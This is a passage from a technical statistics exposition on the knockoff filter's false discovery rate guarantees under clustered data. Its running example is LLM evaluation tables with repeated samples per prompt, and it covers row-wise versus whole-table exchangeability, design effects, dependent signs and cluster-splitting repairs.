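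Because knockoffs are generated randomly, a second run on the same data can produce a different list of predictors. *Derandomized knockoffs* (2022) describes a way to combine several runs while still controlling the false discovery rate. Running the filter several times and reporting only the most appealing list would void the filter's guarantee.

### Where the independence of rows comes in

Both versions of the filter assume independent rows, but in different places. Fixed-X makes this assumption in its error model. The covariance of the inner products equals σ² times the Gram matrix only if the errors are independent and have equal variance, so matching the Gram matrix would not be enough if errors in different rows were correlated.

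In model-X, the analyst assumes independent rows when drawing the knockoffs. The Gaussian recipe generates knockoffs for each row of predictors separately, using new random noise each time. This makes a predictor and its knockoff exchangeable within a single row. The coin-flip argument requires them to be exchangeable across the whole table, because it swaps entire columns, which changes all 2,000 rows at once. Candès and colleagues justify this in their proof "by row independence". If the rows are independent and a swap leaves the distribution of each row unchanged, it also leaves the distribution of the whole table unchanged. That step no longer follows when ten rows come from the same prompt.

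## What must be exchangeable when items come in clusters?

In the running example, the tester has 200 prompts with ten samples each, so the 2,000 rows are not independent. The knockoffs must therefore copy how each predictor's values are related across rows, as well as how the predictors are related within a row.

### The condition for the whole table

Let X now be the full table of predictors, with 2,000 rows and 60 columns, X̃ the table of knockoffs and y the column of outcomes. For every set S of null predictors, (X, X̃, y) must have the same joint distribution before and after the columns in S trade places with their knockoffs. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Knockoffs Inference for Time Series Data*, write the requirement for whole tables in this way because successive months of economic data are no more independent than samples from one prompt. Three conditions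 are enough to meet it:

- Swapping any set of columns with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of X and X̃ unchanged.
- Given X, the knockoffs are independent of y.
- Each null column, taken as a whole, carries no information about the whole column of outcomes once the other columns are known.

The last condition is stricter than the definition of a null predictor for a single row. Suppose an agent keeps notes between attempts at a task, and a random setting controls how many notes it saves. The setting on the first attempt could affect the second attempt's result without affecting the first attempt's own result. The setting would then be null within each row even though the column as a whole is not null.

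*Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter* (2021) explains that the condition for X and X̃ means nobody should be able to detect a swap between them without looking at the outcomes.

### Why drawing row by row is not enough

Let f(xᵢ) be the density of one row of predictors and g(X) the joint density of all the rows. Row-wise knockoffs are drawn so that each row and its knockoff have a joint density h(xᵢ, x̃ᵢ) that no swap changes. Given the original row, the density of the knockoff row is h(xᵢ, x̃ᵢ)/f(xᵢ). Multiplying over all rows gives

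density of (X, X̃) = [g(X) / ∏ f(xᵢ)] × ∏ h(xᵢ, x̃ᵢ).

A swap does not change the product of the h terms. The bracket contains only the original predictors and measures how far the rows are from independence. It equals 1 when the rows are independent, so the swap has no effect. When the rows are dependent, the swap replaces an original column in the bracket with its knockoff, which generally changes the bracket's value. Row-wise drawing therefore works for a dependent table only when the bracket does not involve the swapped column.

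Knowing the exact distribution of a single row does not solve this problem. Barber and colleagues bound how much the false discovery rate can rise when a predictor's distribution is wrong, but here f can be correct. Chi and colleagues extend the bound to dependent rows, for a variant of the filter. For each predictor, they take the log of the ratio between the density of the data and the density of the same data after a swap. For any number ε, the false discovery rate is at most q × e^ε plus the probability that the largest of these log ratios exceeds ε. They warn that with dependent rows, the ratios need not shrink as the data grow.

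What this means for the tester depends on how each predictor gets its values.

### Temperature drawn afresh for each sample

Suppose a random number generator draws each sample's temperature independently of everything else in the table. The density of the temperatures then appears in both the numerator and denominator of the bracket and cancels. A second run of the generator gives a valid knockoff, however similar the outcomes within a prompt are.

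If temperature is null, the real column and its knockoff are two outputs of the same generator, and neither is related to the outcomes. Even someone who knew the difficulty of every prompt could not tell them apart. Candès and colleagues prove their result for independent rows, but they note that it holds conditionally on the outcomes, however the outcomes relate to the predictors. The same argument works for the whole column y in place of a single outcome, provided the predictors meet the whole-table condition.

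This makes the sign of temperature's W score equally likely to be positive or negative. But the false discovery rate covers the entire list, so the other null predictors need valid knockoffs too.

Regression has a similar result. Chetverikov, Hahn and colleagues (2023), in *Standard Errors When a Regressor is Randomly Assigned*, show that the textbook standard error is valid for a randomly drawn predictor even if the errors are clustered or follow a network. For two rows with predictor values d₁ and d₂, centred at zero, and errors ε₁ and ε₂,

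E[d₁ε₁d₂ε₂] = E[d₁] × E[d₂] × E[ε₁ε₂] = 0.

The errors may be strongly correlated, but the random draws cancel the correlation on average. The result covers only the coefficient of the randomly drawn predictor, so other coefficients in the same regression may still need clustered standard errors. It also depends on treating the predictor as random, which separates model-X from fixed-X knockoffs.

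Chetverikov and colleagues find that the textbook formula usually fails when the predictor's effect varies. Suppose a high temperature raises the success rate from 30% to 70% on half of all prompts and lowers it from 70% to 30% on the other half. The average success rate across prompts is 50% at either temperature, so temperature is null in any single row. It is not null for the whole column, because two samples from one prompt agree more often when their temperatures match.

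With 200 prompts drawn at random, the two kinds will rarely balance exactly. If half the samples have a high temperature, the variance of the temperature coefficient is about 2.4 times that of its knockoff, and the W score is positive about 64% of the time. These figures come from a calculation that is not in the papers cited here. Few testers would call it a mistake to select temperature here, since temperature strongly affects the results.

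### Prompt length, which is the same in all ten samples

Prompt length is the same in all ten rows for a prompt. A row-wise knockoff takes ten different values in those rows, so you can tell which column is real by looking at a single prompt.

In the earlier example with word count and sentence count, correlation between the predictors only partly hides the difference. The knockoff of word count had a mean that depended on the two real counts, plus random noise with variance 0.36. Ten samples of one prompt share this mean but receive separate noise, so across prompts, the knockoff values of two samples from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.64, while their real word counts have a correlation of 1.

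After a swap, the table would contain a prompt whose length changed from sample to sample, which is impossible. The bound of Chi and colleagues does not apply, because it requires that any table that can occur before a swap can also occur after it.

The knockoff fails as a control because prompts differ in difficulty for reasons the table does not record. In a sample of 200 prompts, a null prompt length will have some chance correlation with this difficulty, typically about 1/√200, or 0.07. Each prompt's length is the same in all ten of its rows, so the extra rows do not reduce this correlation. The knockoff has separate noise in each row, which largely averages out within a prompt, so it correlates less with difficulty. The null predictor therefore gets a positive W score more than half the time.

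A flexible importance measure can make this worse. If few prompts have the same length, a random forest can use length to recognise a prompt, just as it could recognise a repository from its file counts. The row-wise knockoff of length is much less useful for recognising prompts.

Bacci, Grilli and Rampichini (2026), in *Variable selection via knockoffs for clustered data*, point out that existing knockoff generators do not keep the knockoffs of cluster-level predictors constant within clusters. They blame this for their poor results when selecting predictors at both levels together.

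### Answer length, which has a prompt part and a sample part

Many predictors fall between these extremes. Some prompts call for long answers, but answer length also varies between samples of the same prompt. It is therefore the sum of a part that all ten samples share and a part that is new in each.

A predictor such as answer length has its own intraclass correlation, ρₓ, separate from the outcome's. Suppose ρₓ is 0.3, and answer length is scaled to variance 1 and unrelated to the other predictors. Its row-wise knockoff can then be a fresh draw with no correlation between rows. Each knockoff value looks realistic, but the averages over each prompt's ten samples vary too little. Their variance is 0.10, compared with (1 + 9 × 0.3)/10 = 0.37 for the real column, and this difference is easy to see with 200 prompts.

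If answer length is Gaussian, the log ratio of Chi and colleagues averages about 1.56 per prompt in this example, or 313 over all 200 prompts, so the bound on the false discovery rate is useless. Even an intraclass correlation of 0.01 would give an average of about 0.8, and e^0.8 is more than 2. These numbers measure how easily someone could detect the swap, not how badly the filter would perform, because a particular W score may depend little on the difference.

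A valid knockoff has to reproduce how answer length varies both between prompts and within them, and how each part is related to the other predictors. A correlation computed over all rows can hide these relationships. Suppose prompts that call for long answers also call for many reasoning steps, but within a prompt, the longer answers tend to contain fewer steps. The two relationships could cancel in the overall correlation, and a row-wise Gaussian recipe would then generate knockoffs as if length and steps were unrelated.

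Geneticists face a version of this problem when a study includes relatives, who share long stretches of DNA. *Controlling the false discovery rate in GWAS with population structure* (2020) handles it by modelling the DNA of relatives jointly instead of one person at a time.

### A feature that tracks unmeasured difficulty

Suppose the table records whether a prompt contains a technical term, but has no measure of the prompt's difficulty. The term itself does not affect the model, but people who write hard prompts tend to use more technical terms.

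The technical term is not null in this table because it carries information about the outcome even when the other 59 predictors are known. Tidal range would similarly predict how bright the night is in a table that omits the phase of the moon. If the filter selects the technical term, that is a correct discovery by the filter's definition, and no knockoff construction could prevent it.

Better knockoffs can account for an accidental correlation like the one between prompt length and difficulty, but the link between technical terms and difficulty exists in the whole population of prompts.

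If a tester adds a column identifying each prompt to remove the confounding, all 40 prompt-level predictors become null by definition, because prompt length, topic and the rest add no information once the prompt is known. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme version of this problem, in which three predictors are linked by an exact equation and all count as null even though they determine the outcome's distribution. With the column added, the tester could still study temperature, because it varies within a prompt. To study technical terms, the tester could instead measure difficulty separately or insert the terms at random.

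### Correlated errors in fixed-X knockoffs

In fixed-X knockoffs, all the randomness comes from the errors. Let M be the table containing all 120 columns, 60 originals and 60 knockoffs, and let G = MᵀM be its Gram matrix. If the errors have covariance matrix Ω, the inner products of the columns with the outcome, Mᵀy, are Gaussian with

mean = MᵀXβ and covariance = MᵀΩM.

With independent errors of equal variance, the covariance is σ²G, which no swap changes.

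Suppose instead that any two errors from the same prompt have correlation ρ. Let T be the table of prompt totals, which adds up the ten rows of M for each prompt and so has 200 rows. The covariance becomes

MᵀΩM = σ² × [(1 − ρ)G + ρTᵀT].

Matching the Gram matrix still keeps the mean and the term in G unchanged when we swap null predictors with their knockoffs, but it does not control TᵀT, the Gram matrix of the prompt totals. For the guarantee to hold, the swap must also leave TᵀT unchanged. This condition follows directly from Barber and Candès's proof, although their paper considers only independent errors.

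The condition can fail for a predictor such as prompt length, which is constant within prompts. When such a column is scaled to unit norm, its squared prompt totals add up to 10. At ρ = 0.5, its inner product with the errors has variance σ² × (0.5 + 0.5 × 10) = 5.5σ², where 5.5 is the design effect. If prompt length is uncorrelated with the other predictors, its knockoff can be any column of the same norm that is perpendicular to all the predictors. Software that picks this column without regard to prompts will usually produce one whose squared prompt totals add up to about 1, which gives a variance close to σ². If prompt length is a null predictor, its chance association with the outcome is then typically more than twice as large as its knockoff's, even though the Gram matrix matches perfectly.

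For a predictor with intraclass correlation ρₓ in clusters of m rows, the variance is approximately

σ² × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ × ρₓ].

This gives 2.35σ² for answer length and about σ² for random temperature. The sampled temperature column will not have an intraclass correlation of exactly zero, so the fixed-X guarantee holds only approximately for it.

If the outcomes were unrelated within prompts once the predictors were known, prompt-level columns would pose no special problem for fixed-X knockoffs.

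### When many models answer the same prompts

So far, each row has belonged to one prompt, and different prompts have been unrelated. Suppose the tester now sends each of the 200 prompts once to each of 20 models. Each of the 4,000 rows then shares its prompt with 19 other rows and its model with 199 others. Statisticians call this a crossed design.

No group of rows is independent of the rest. Model A's answer to prompt 1 and model B's answer to prompt 2 share neither a prompt nor a model, but both are related to model B's answer to prompt 1. Splitting the table by prompt puts answers from the same model in different groups, and splitting it by model does the same to answers to the same prompt.

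Thinning the data also has a drawback, since each run of the filter uses fewer rows. For time series, Chi and colleagues divide the data into sets of widely spaced rows, run the filter on each set and combine the results. With one model and ten samples per prompt, the tester could keep one sample per prompt, which would leave 200 rows. In the crossed table, a set in which no two rows share a prompt or a model can have at most 20 rows.

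Model-X knockoffs make the problem more manageable, because only dependence among the predictors matters:

- **Order of the answer options:** If the tester draws it at random for every row, row-wise knockoffs remain valid.
- **Prompt length:** The knockoff needs one value per prompt, repeated for all 20 models. The lengths must be independent between prompts, but it does not matter that the results of each model resemble one another.
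- **Size of the model:** There are only 20 values, and models from the same developer may have related sizes, so even these may not be independent.
- **Answer length:** Some prompts call for long answers and some models are wordy. The knockoff has to copy both patterns, so the tester must draw it jointly for all 4,000 rows.

For fixed-X knockoffs, differences between models add another term to the error covariance, so the Gram matrix of the model totals must also stay the same when a predictor is swapped with its knockoff. Suppose differences between prompts account for 50% of the error variance and differences between models for 10%. After centring, the predictor's inner product with the errors has variance 0.4σ² + 0.5 × 20σ² = 10.4σ² for prompt length and 0.4σ² + 0.1 × 200σ² = 20.4σ² for model size. This variance is larger for model size, even though models account for much less of the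 error variance than prompts do, because each model covers 200 rows and each prompt covers only 20.

### The econometric rule for clustering

Economists have faced a similar question in deciding which groupings their standard errors should account for. Workers' earnings, for example, may be correlated within states, age groups and occupations. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue that the choice depends on whether the researchers sampled whole clusters from a larger population and whether the treatment was assigned by cluster, rather than on correlation in the outcomes.

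In this framework, each cluster has its own probability of treatment. Assignment is random if the probability is the same in every cluster (as with temperature), clustered if it is always 0 or 1 (as with prompt length), and partially clustered in between (as with answer length). For example, if a tester added a hint to 80% of the samples for half of the prompts and to 20% for the other half, the hint would have an intraclass correlation of 0.36.

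Abadie and colleagues show how much the treatment of clusters can change standard errors, using census data on 2.6 million people grouped into the 50 states, Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia. They estimated the relationship between earnings and an indicator for states where many residents had attended college. Clustering by state raised the standard error from 0.0012 to 0.0312. When they used each person's own college attendance instead, the conventional clustered standard error was 0.0269, but their corrected estimate was only 0.0035.

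Under their rule, as under model-X knockoffs, similar outcomes are not a problem in themselves. The part of the rule about sampling does not create a difficulty for the temperature example, even though a benchmark nearly always contains only some of the prompts it could have contained. In their variance formula, clustered sampling matters only if the treatment effect differs between clusters. A predictor that is null for the whole column has no effect in any cluster, so the sampling term disappears. Since a false discovery is by definition a null predictor, the part of the rule about assignment is the relevant one for the filter's guarantee.

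The comparison is limited because nobody assigns lengths to prompts. A tester who samples prompts also samples their lengths, one per cluster. Abadie and colleagues also assume that treatment probabilities are drawn at random, which rules out a link like the one between technical terms and difficulty.

The rule also implies that adjusting for clusters unnecessarily can do harm. In an earlier version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated about 100,000 people in 100 clusters and assigned each person to treatment by a fair coin. The treatment effect was +1 in half the clusters and −1 in the other half. The clustered standard error was 0.100 and the ordinary robust standard error was 0.004. The smaller figure was correct for the average effect in that population, because the sample included people from every cluster.

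A tester can make a similar mistake by keeping every knockoff constant within prompts as a precaution. The knockoff of temperature would then follow prompt difficulty more closely than the real temperature does. If temperature were null, its W score would be negative more than half the time. Extra negative scores raise the knockoff+ threshold, so the filter would tend to miss real predictors.

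## How many false discoveries follow if the clusters are ignored?

In the running example, row-wise knockoffs give a null prompt length a positive W score about 74% of the time. Among large scores, close to 100% are positive. A tester who aims for a false discovery rate of 20% could get a list in which more than half the discoveries are false. These figures and the other unsourced calculations below are not in the papers cited here.

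### How often a null prompt length scores above zero

Let D be the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is 5.5 in the running example. (The Gaussian recipe for knockoffs used D for a matrix.) Let the W score be the absolute inner product of prompt length with the outcome, minus the same quantity for its knockoff. Suppose prompt length is scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, is null, and is unrelated to the other predictors. Its row-wise knockoff is then a fresh draw in every row.

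Subtract the average outcome from each row's outcome and call the result rᵢ. Every row of prompt k has the same length, x_k, so the inner product for prompt length is

A = Σ xᵢrᵢ = Σ x_k R_k,

where R_k is the total of the rᵢ in prompt k. The inner product for the knockoff, B = Σ x̃ᵢrᵢ, does not simplify in this way, because the knockoff has a separate value in each row.

Since prompt length is null, we can hold the outcomes fixed and treat the lengths as random. The variance of A is then the sum of the R_k², and the variance of B is the sum of the rᵢ². If the outcome has variance σ², each rᵢ² averages about σ² and each R_k² averages about mσ²D. The second average comes from the same sum of variances and covariances that produced the design effect. A therefore has D times the variance of B. With 2,000 rows and σ² = 1, the standard deviation is about 105 for A (prompt length) and 45 for B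 (its knockoff).

Both inner products add up many terms, so both are close to normal, and they are independent of each other. The W score is positive when |A| exceeds |B|. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables has a Cauchy distribution, which gives

chance of a positive W score = (2/π) × arctan(√D).

This is 0.5 when D = 1 and 0.74 when D = 5.5.

Adding prompts does not lower the chance, because D does not depend on the number of prompts. The chance is 74% with either 200 or 20,000 prompts. Drawing more samples from each prompt raises it to 81% with 20 samples per prompt and 91% with 100.

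### Why the largest scores are the most biased

The filter looks for a cutoff above which there are many positive scores and few negative ones, so the signs of the largest scores matter most. Let w be the size of a null W score, measured in standard deviations of B. To find the odds that the score is positive, compare the density of |A| − |B| at w with its density at −w. Each density is an integral over the smaller of the two inner products. Completing the square in both integrals produces the same factor, exp(−w²/(2(D + 1))), which cancels and leaves

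odds of a positive sign = Q(w/√(D(D + 1))) / Q(w√(D/(D + 1))),

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

With D = 5.5, the odds are about 1.4 to 1 at w = 0.5, 11 to 1 at w = 2 and 106 to 1 at w = 3. The proof of the filter's guarantee requires even odds at every value of w.

A design effect of 5.5 is modest for repeated sampling. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open models judge whether an answer agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item. On the half of their data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so D ranged from 5.5 to 9.4. For code generation, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) gives intraclass correlations of 0.59 to 0.95, so ten samples per task would give a D between 6.3 and 9.6. Didenko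 and colleagues ran each of their 225 test scenarios 30 times at temperature zero. The runs barely differed, so treating them as independent would have made standard errors about 5.5 times too small, which corresponds to a D of about 30.

| Null predictor with row-wise knockoffs | Variance ratio | Chance of a positive score | Odds at w = 2 | Odds at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, drawn afresh for each sample | 1 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
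| Answer length, running example | 2.35 | 63% | 5 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| Prompt length, running example | 5.5 | 74% | 11 to 1 | 106 to 1 |
| Item-level feature, ten ratings with correlation 0.93 | 9.4 | 80% | 15 to 1 | 175 to 1 |
| Item-level feature, 30 nearly identical runs | 30 | 89% | 19 to 1 | 291 to 1 |

Large clusters can lead to false discoveries even when their members are only slightly alike. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, into 14 subjects with about 859 questions each, and analyses the difference between two models' scores on each question. Across nine pairs of models, the median intraclass correlation was only 0.001, but this gave a design effect of 1.88. One pair had a design effect of 31.5, because most of the gap between the two models came from particular subjects. A feature that is constant within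 subjects, such as whether the subject involves mathematics, would be exposed to this variance inflation. The formulas above are only a rough guide for such a feature, because 14 clusters are too few for the normal approximation.

### From biased signs to a false list

Suppose all 60 predictors in the running example are null and uncorrelated. The 40 prompt-level predictors have the bias just described, but the 20 sample-level predictors have none if they are drawn at random for each sample. At q = 0.2, the filter selects at least one predictor whenever the five largest scores are all positive. With valid knockoffs, it would select at least one in about 3% of datasets. With row-wise knockoffs, the five largest scores are all positive in more than 90% of datasets. Since every predictor is null, the false discovery rate is also above 90%.

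Now suppose that ten of the prompt-level predictors are real and have scores larger than those of any null. This leaves 30 null prompt-level predictors and 20 null sample-level ones. Replacing the counts in the knockoff+ rule with their averages gives a rough idea of the result:

| Target rate | Cutoff (in standard deviations of B) | Predictors selected | Null predictors among them | Share that is false |
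|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.95 | about 27 | about 17 | about 60% |
| 0.1 | 1.65 | about 20 | about 10 | about 50% |

Halving the target barely improves the list. The filter uses the negative scores to estimate how many nulls lie above the cutoff, but there are too few negative scores, so the estimate is too low. At the cutoff of 1.65, on average, about nine null prompt-level predictors score above it and fewer than one scores below −1.65.

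The poor results that Bacci and colleagues had when they mixed predictors from both levels point the same way.

### What the calculation leaves out

Correlation between predictors weakens the bias. In the earlier example, word count and sentence count had a correlation of 0.8. The knockoff of word count was partly built from both real counts, so it shared some of the real word count's chance association with difficulty. If both counts are null, word count has a positive score about 58% of the time instead of 74%.

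The importance measure also matters. When the columns are uncorrelated, the lasso shrinks every inner product by a fixed penalty and sets the small ones to zero. This removes many small scores, which are the most evenly split between positive and negative. With a penalty of two standard deviations of B, about 93% of the non-zero scores of null prompt-level predictors are positive.

A good model of the outcome can reduce false discoveries. If the real predictors explain why some prompts are harder than others, and the importance measure adjusts for them, then the intraclass correlation that matters is that of the remaining variation, which may be much smaller than 0.5. But the variables in an evaluation table seldom explain difficulty completely, which is usually why people run the analysis.

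The same bias arises with fixed-X knockoffs made without regard to prompts, since the variance ratio there is also about 5.5.

### The general bound for imperfect knockoffs

A more general way to ask about the damage is to measure how far the knockoffs are from valid ones. Barber and colleagues did this for independent rows. Let p_true be the true density of a predictor given the other predictors in its row, and let p_used be the density that the analyst used to make its knockoff. For predictor j, they define

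L_j = Σ log [ p_true(xᵢ) × p_used(x̃ᵢ) / (p_used(xᵢ) × p_true(x̃ᵢ)) ],

where the sum runs over the rows. If the analyst used the right density, L_j is zero. A large positive value means that the data make it easy to tell the real column from its knockoff. The bound has the same form as the one for dependent rows. For any ε ≥ 0,

false discovery rate ≤ q × e^ε + P(largest L_j among the null predictors > ε).

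If every L_j stays below 0.1, a filter with a 20% target has a false discovery rate of at most 22.1%. This bound holds however the outcome depends on the predictors, and for any W scores that change sign when a predictor and its knockoff are swapped.

Barber and colleagues also proved a partial converse. If L_j is at least ε with probability c, then there is a selection procedure whose false discovery rate is exactly q when p_used is correct, but at least q × (1 + c(1 − e^−ε)) when it is not. For small errors, this lower bound is close to the upper bound. With c = 1, ε = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the lower bound is 21.9% and the upper bound is 22.1%. The gap widens for large errors, because the lower bound can never exceed 2q while the upper bound grows without limit. The proof uses a specially designed test, not the knockoff filter, so the converse doesn't show how much an incorrect p_used would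 raise the filter's false discovery rate.

L_j is a sum of terms computed separately for each row, so it does not measure the error in a row-wise knockoff of prompt length. If the tester knows the distribution of lengths, L_j is zero and the bound is falsely reassuring.

The extension by Chi and colleagues compares whole tables, so its bound does reflect the error. But the swapped table is impossible, so the log ratio is infinite and the right-hand side of the bound is always above 1.

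### Measuring only what the scores can detect

Because their bound covers even W scores designed to exploit flaws in the knockoffs, Barber and colleagues also give a second version, in which L_j can be replaced by a measure of how well the W scores alone distinguish a predictor from its knockoff. One of their examples is a score that depends only on the two inner products with the outcome, as in the calculation above. If those inner products are a and b, in standard deviations of B, the log of the odds that a belongs to the real prompt length and b to the knockoff, instead of the reverse, is

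E = ½ × (a² − b²) × (1 − 1/D).

With D = 5.5, a = 3 and b = 1, this is 3.27, or odds of about 26 to 1. The measure is now finite but still gives no useful limit in the running example. At q = 0.2, the bound is below 1 only if ε is less than 1.61. More than a third of null prompt-level predictors have an E above 1.61, so the largest E among 40 of them almost certainly exceeds it.

The theorem still limits false discoveries separately for the null predictors whose knockoffs are good, even if other knockoffs in the table are bad. For a temperature drawn afresh for each sample, the odds are even, so null predictors of this type make up at most a share q of the list on average. In the example with ten real predictors and q = 0.2, about 14 of the 17 false discoveries are prompt-level, and only two or three of the 27 selected predictors are null sample-level ones. A tester who has already run the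 filter with row-wise knockoffs therefore has most reason to distrust the prompt-level predictors on the list.

The original measure can also greatly overstate the harm from mild errors. In *ARK*, Fan, Gao and Lv (2023) consider Gaussian knockoffs drawn for predictors that follow a heavy-tailed t distribution. With 2,000 rows and 60 predictors, the bound of Barber and colleagues would approach q only if the t distribution had far more than 350 degrees of freedom, making it almost indistinguishable from a Gaussian. Fan and colleagues instead require the knockoffs to be close in value to some set of perfect knockoffs. Under this condition and some further assumptions about the model, the false discovery rate approaches its target even when the tails are much heavier.

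Their theorems assume independent rows, but the idea helps to separate mild clustering from severe clustering. For example, if answer length has an intraclass correlation of 0.01, its row-wise knockoff can be within about a tenth of a standard deviation of a perfect one, and its W score is positive 50.7% of the time if it is null. The whole-table bound was already useless for such a predictor. A perfect knockoff for prompt length would have to be constant within prompts, so the row-wise knockoff is not close to any perfect one.

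### Signs that move together

Even if each sign were unbiased, the proof would still require the signs of the null scores to be independent of one another, given the sizes of the null scores and the scores of the real predictors. *Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence* (by a different Zhang, 2026) examines the case where every null score is symmetric around zero but the signs are linked.

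The simplest example has eleven null scores and q = 0.1. A hidden fair coin is tossed once for the whole dataset. If it lands heads, each score is positive with probability 0.9, and if it lands tails, with probability 0.1. Anyone who looked at a single score over many datasets would find it positive half the time. But the knockoff+ ratio for the k largest scores is at least 1/k, so the filter selects something only when the ten largest are all positive. The chance of this is

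½ × (0.9¹⁰ + 0.1¹⁰) = 0.174.

All eleven are null, so 0.174 is the false discovery rate. With independent fair signs it would be 1/1,024.

The failure also occurs when some effects are real. In another simulation at the same target, Zhang used 90 null scores and 10 scores from real effects. A hidden coin flip set the null scores' probability of being positive to either 0.95 or 0.05. The false discovery rate was 44%, and the procedure found 49% of the real effects.

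A shared source of noise has the same effect as the coin. Suppose that all m scores are null and

Wᵢ = √r × Z₀ + √(1 − r) × Zᵢ,

where the Z's are independent standard normal variables and r is the correlation between any two scores. Zhang proves that for every fixed r above zero, however small, the false discovery rate approaches one half as m grows. When Z₀ is positive, it shifts all the scores upward, and far enough from zero the positive scores outnumber the negative ones by any required factor. When Z₀ is negative, the imbalance favours the negative scores and the filter selects nothing. If real effects are present but all the null scores still respond to Z₀ in the same direction, the rate can't exceed (1 + q)/2, or 55% at q = 0.1.

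The rate approaches one half very slowly as the number of scores grows, so this limit is less of a concern for a table of 60 predictors. In Zhang's simulations at q = 0.1, a correlation of 0.1 gave a false discovery rate of 10.0% with 200 scores and 15.2% with 1,000. With a correlation of 0.05, the rate was only 11.0% with 5,000 scores. But a strong correlation can raise the rate even in a short list. With eleven scores and a correlation of 0.8, the rate is at least 12.3%.

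Checking the correlations between scores does not rule out the problem. If some null scores respond to the shared noise in one direction and some in the other, the false discovery rate can come arbitrarily close to 100%. Zhang also simulated 500 null scores that were pairwise uncorrelated but whose signs depended on a common factor, and the rate reached 99.5%.

### When clustered evaluations link the signs

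Zhang's results concern the threshold applied to dependent scores. They do not show a flaw in the knockoff filter, because valid knockoffs make the signs of the null predictors' scores independent even when the predictors are strongly correlated. In evaluation data, the danger comes from scores that resemble knockoff scores but whose null signs are not independent.

Similar outcomes within prompts are not enough to make the signs dependent. With the outcomes held fixed, as in the calculation for prompt length, uncorrelated predictors had independent scores. Each sign was biased, but knowing one gave no information about another.

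A tester who notices that row-wise knockoffs vary within prompts might instead shuffle the prompt-level columns between whole prompts, using the same shuffle for every column. Each copy is then constant within prompts, and if all the predictors are null, each W score is positive half the time. But the signs of the scores can depend on one another. Word count, character count and sentence count are correlated, so if one happens to be associated with difficulty in this sample of prompts, the others probably are too. The scores of two null predictors have the same sign about 67% of the time if the predictors have a correlation of 0.8, and 82% of the time if the correlation is 0.95.

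Pooling results from several models can also link the signs. Suppose a tester runs the filter on 20 models that answered the same prompts, using valid knockoffs, and applies one threshold to all 1,200 scores. A chance association between prompt length and difficulty would tend to appear in all 20 models at once. In the extreme case, the 20 scores for prompt length are the largest in the pool and always share a sign, so all 20 are positive half the time. The ratio is then 1/20, which is below q = 0.1, so the filter selects them. If every predictor is null, the false discovery rate is therefore at least 50%. Computing one score per predictor from all the models' results would avoid this, because a swap would then reverse only one sign.

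Two null scores can also tend to have opposite signs. With row-wise knockoffs for the word count and sentence count in the earlier example, the signs match only about 31% of the time.

### Repairs based on sign odds

Zhang shows that making the threshold stricter, for instance by adding 5 to the number of negative scores instead of 1, cannot solve the problem in general. The result covers any fixed rule that uses only the numbers of positive and negative scores beyond the cutoff, and that never becomes harder to satisfy when positive scores are added or negative ones removed. At any target below one half, either the rule never selects anything, or some set of linked null scores pushes its false discovery rate close to one half. This is because the two counts are the same whether an excess of positive signs comes from luck or from a shared cause.

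A valid repair needs information about how the signs are linked. For each null score, consider the odds that it is positive, given its size and all the other scores. Valid knockoffs make these odds even. Zhang gives two ways to lower the level at which the filter runs when they are not, so that the false discovery rate stays below a target α:

- **Set aside rare cases.** Find a number Γ that the largest odds exceed with probability at most δ, and run the filter at (α − δ)/Γ. This uses the same argument as the bound of Barber and colleagues.
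- **Average the odds.** In each dataset, take the largest odds among the null predictors with negative scores, or 1 if that is larger. Let M be the average of this number over datasets, and run the filter at α/M.

Whether averaging the odds or setting aside rare cases works better depends on how the scores are related. Zhang compared them on 5,000 scores, 250 of them real effects, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. When all the scores had a correlation of 0.05, the unadjusted threshold had a false discovery rate of 16.3%. Averaging the odds lowered it to 5.6% and still found 92% of the real effects, while setting aside rare cases found almost none. In another simulation, the null signs were independent in 82% of datasets and all identical in the other 18%. Setting aside rare cases then found 98% of the real effects, and averaging the odds found only 9%.

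Both repairs require knowledge that a tester rarely has. A tester can compute Γ and M if the scores are Gaussian with a known covariance matrix. Otherwise, Zhang suggests estimating the odds from separate datasets in which every predictor is known to be null, assuming the same odds apply there. These datasets must be independent of the one under test, so reshuffling the outcomes of the existing evaluation would not work. Zhang also describes an exact repair that adds noise to the scores, but it can remove most of the filter's power.

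The bias from row-wise knockoffs is too large for the same repairs to work, although in principle they cover biased signs because they depend only on the odds. With 40 null prompt-level predictors and D = 5.5, the largest score is typically near 5 standard deviations of B, where the odds of a positive sign are above 10,000 to 1. The first repair would therefore lower the level to almost zero. For the second, M is about 13, which lowers a target of 20% to a level of about 1.5%. The filter would then need more than 60 positive scores to select anything, and the table has only 60 predictors.

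## Does it help to test prompt-level and sample-level predictors separately?

Testing the two kinds of predictor separately solves most of the problem for prompt-level predictors. Averaging the ten outcomes for each prompt leaves one row per prompt, so a row-wise knockoff can no longer vary within a prompt. The problem is harder to fix for sample-level predictors, because the method subtracts each prompt's average from them. The resulting values must sum to zero within each prompt, a constraint that ordinary knockoffs don't satisfy.

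### Splitting a predictor into a mean and deviations

Bacci and colleagues proposed the method in February 2026 for clustered data in general, such as repeated measurements of the same people. It has four steps:

1. Replace each sample-level predictor with two columns, one for its mean in the cluster and one for each row's deviation from that mean. If three answers to a prompt have 200, 300 and 400 words, the mean is 300 in all three rows and the deviations are −100, 0 and 100.
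2. Run the filter on the deviations alone, using every row and the original outcome.
3. Make a second table with one row per cluster. Its outcome is the cluster's average outcome, and its columns are the prompt-level predictors and the means from step 1.
4. Run the filter on the second table, weighting each row by the size of its cluster. If all clusters have the same size, the weights make no difference.

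The deviations sum to zero in every cluster, so they are uncorrelated with any column that is constant within clusters. When two blocks of predictors are uncorrelated with each other, each block's least-squares coefficients are the same whether the analyst fits the blocks together or separately. Bacci and colleagues assume a linear model in which all outcomes in a cluster share a random shift.

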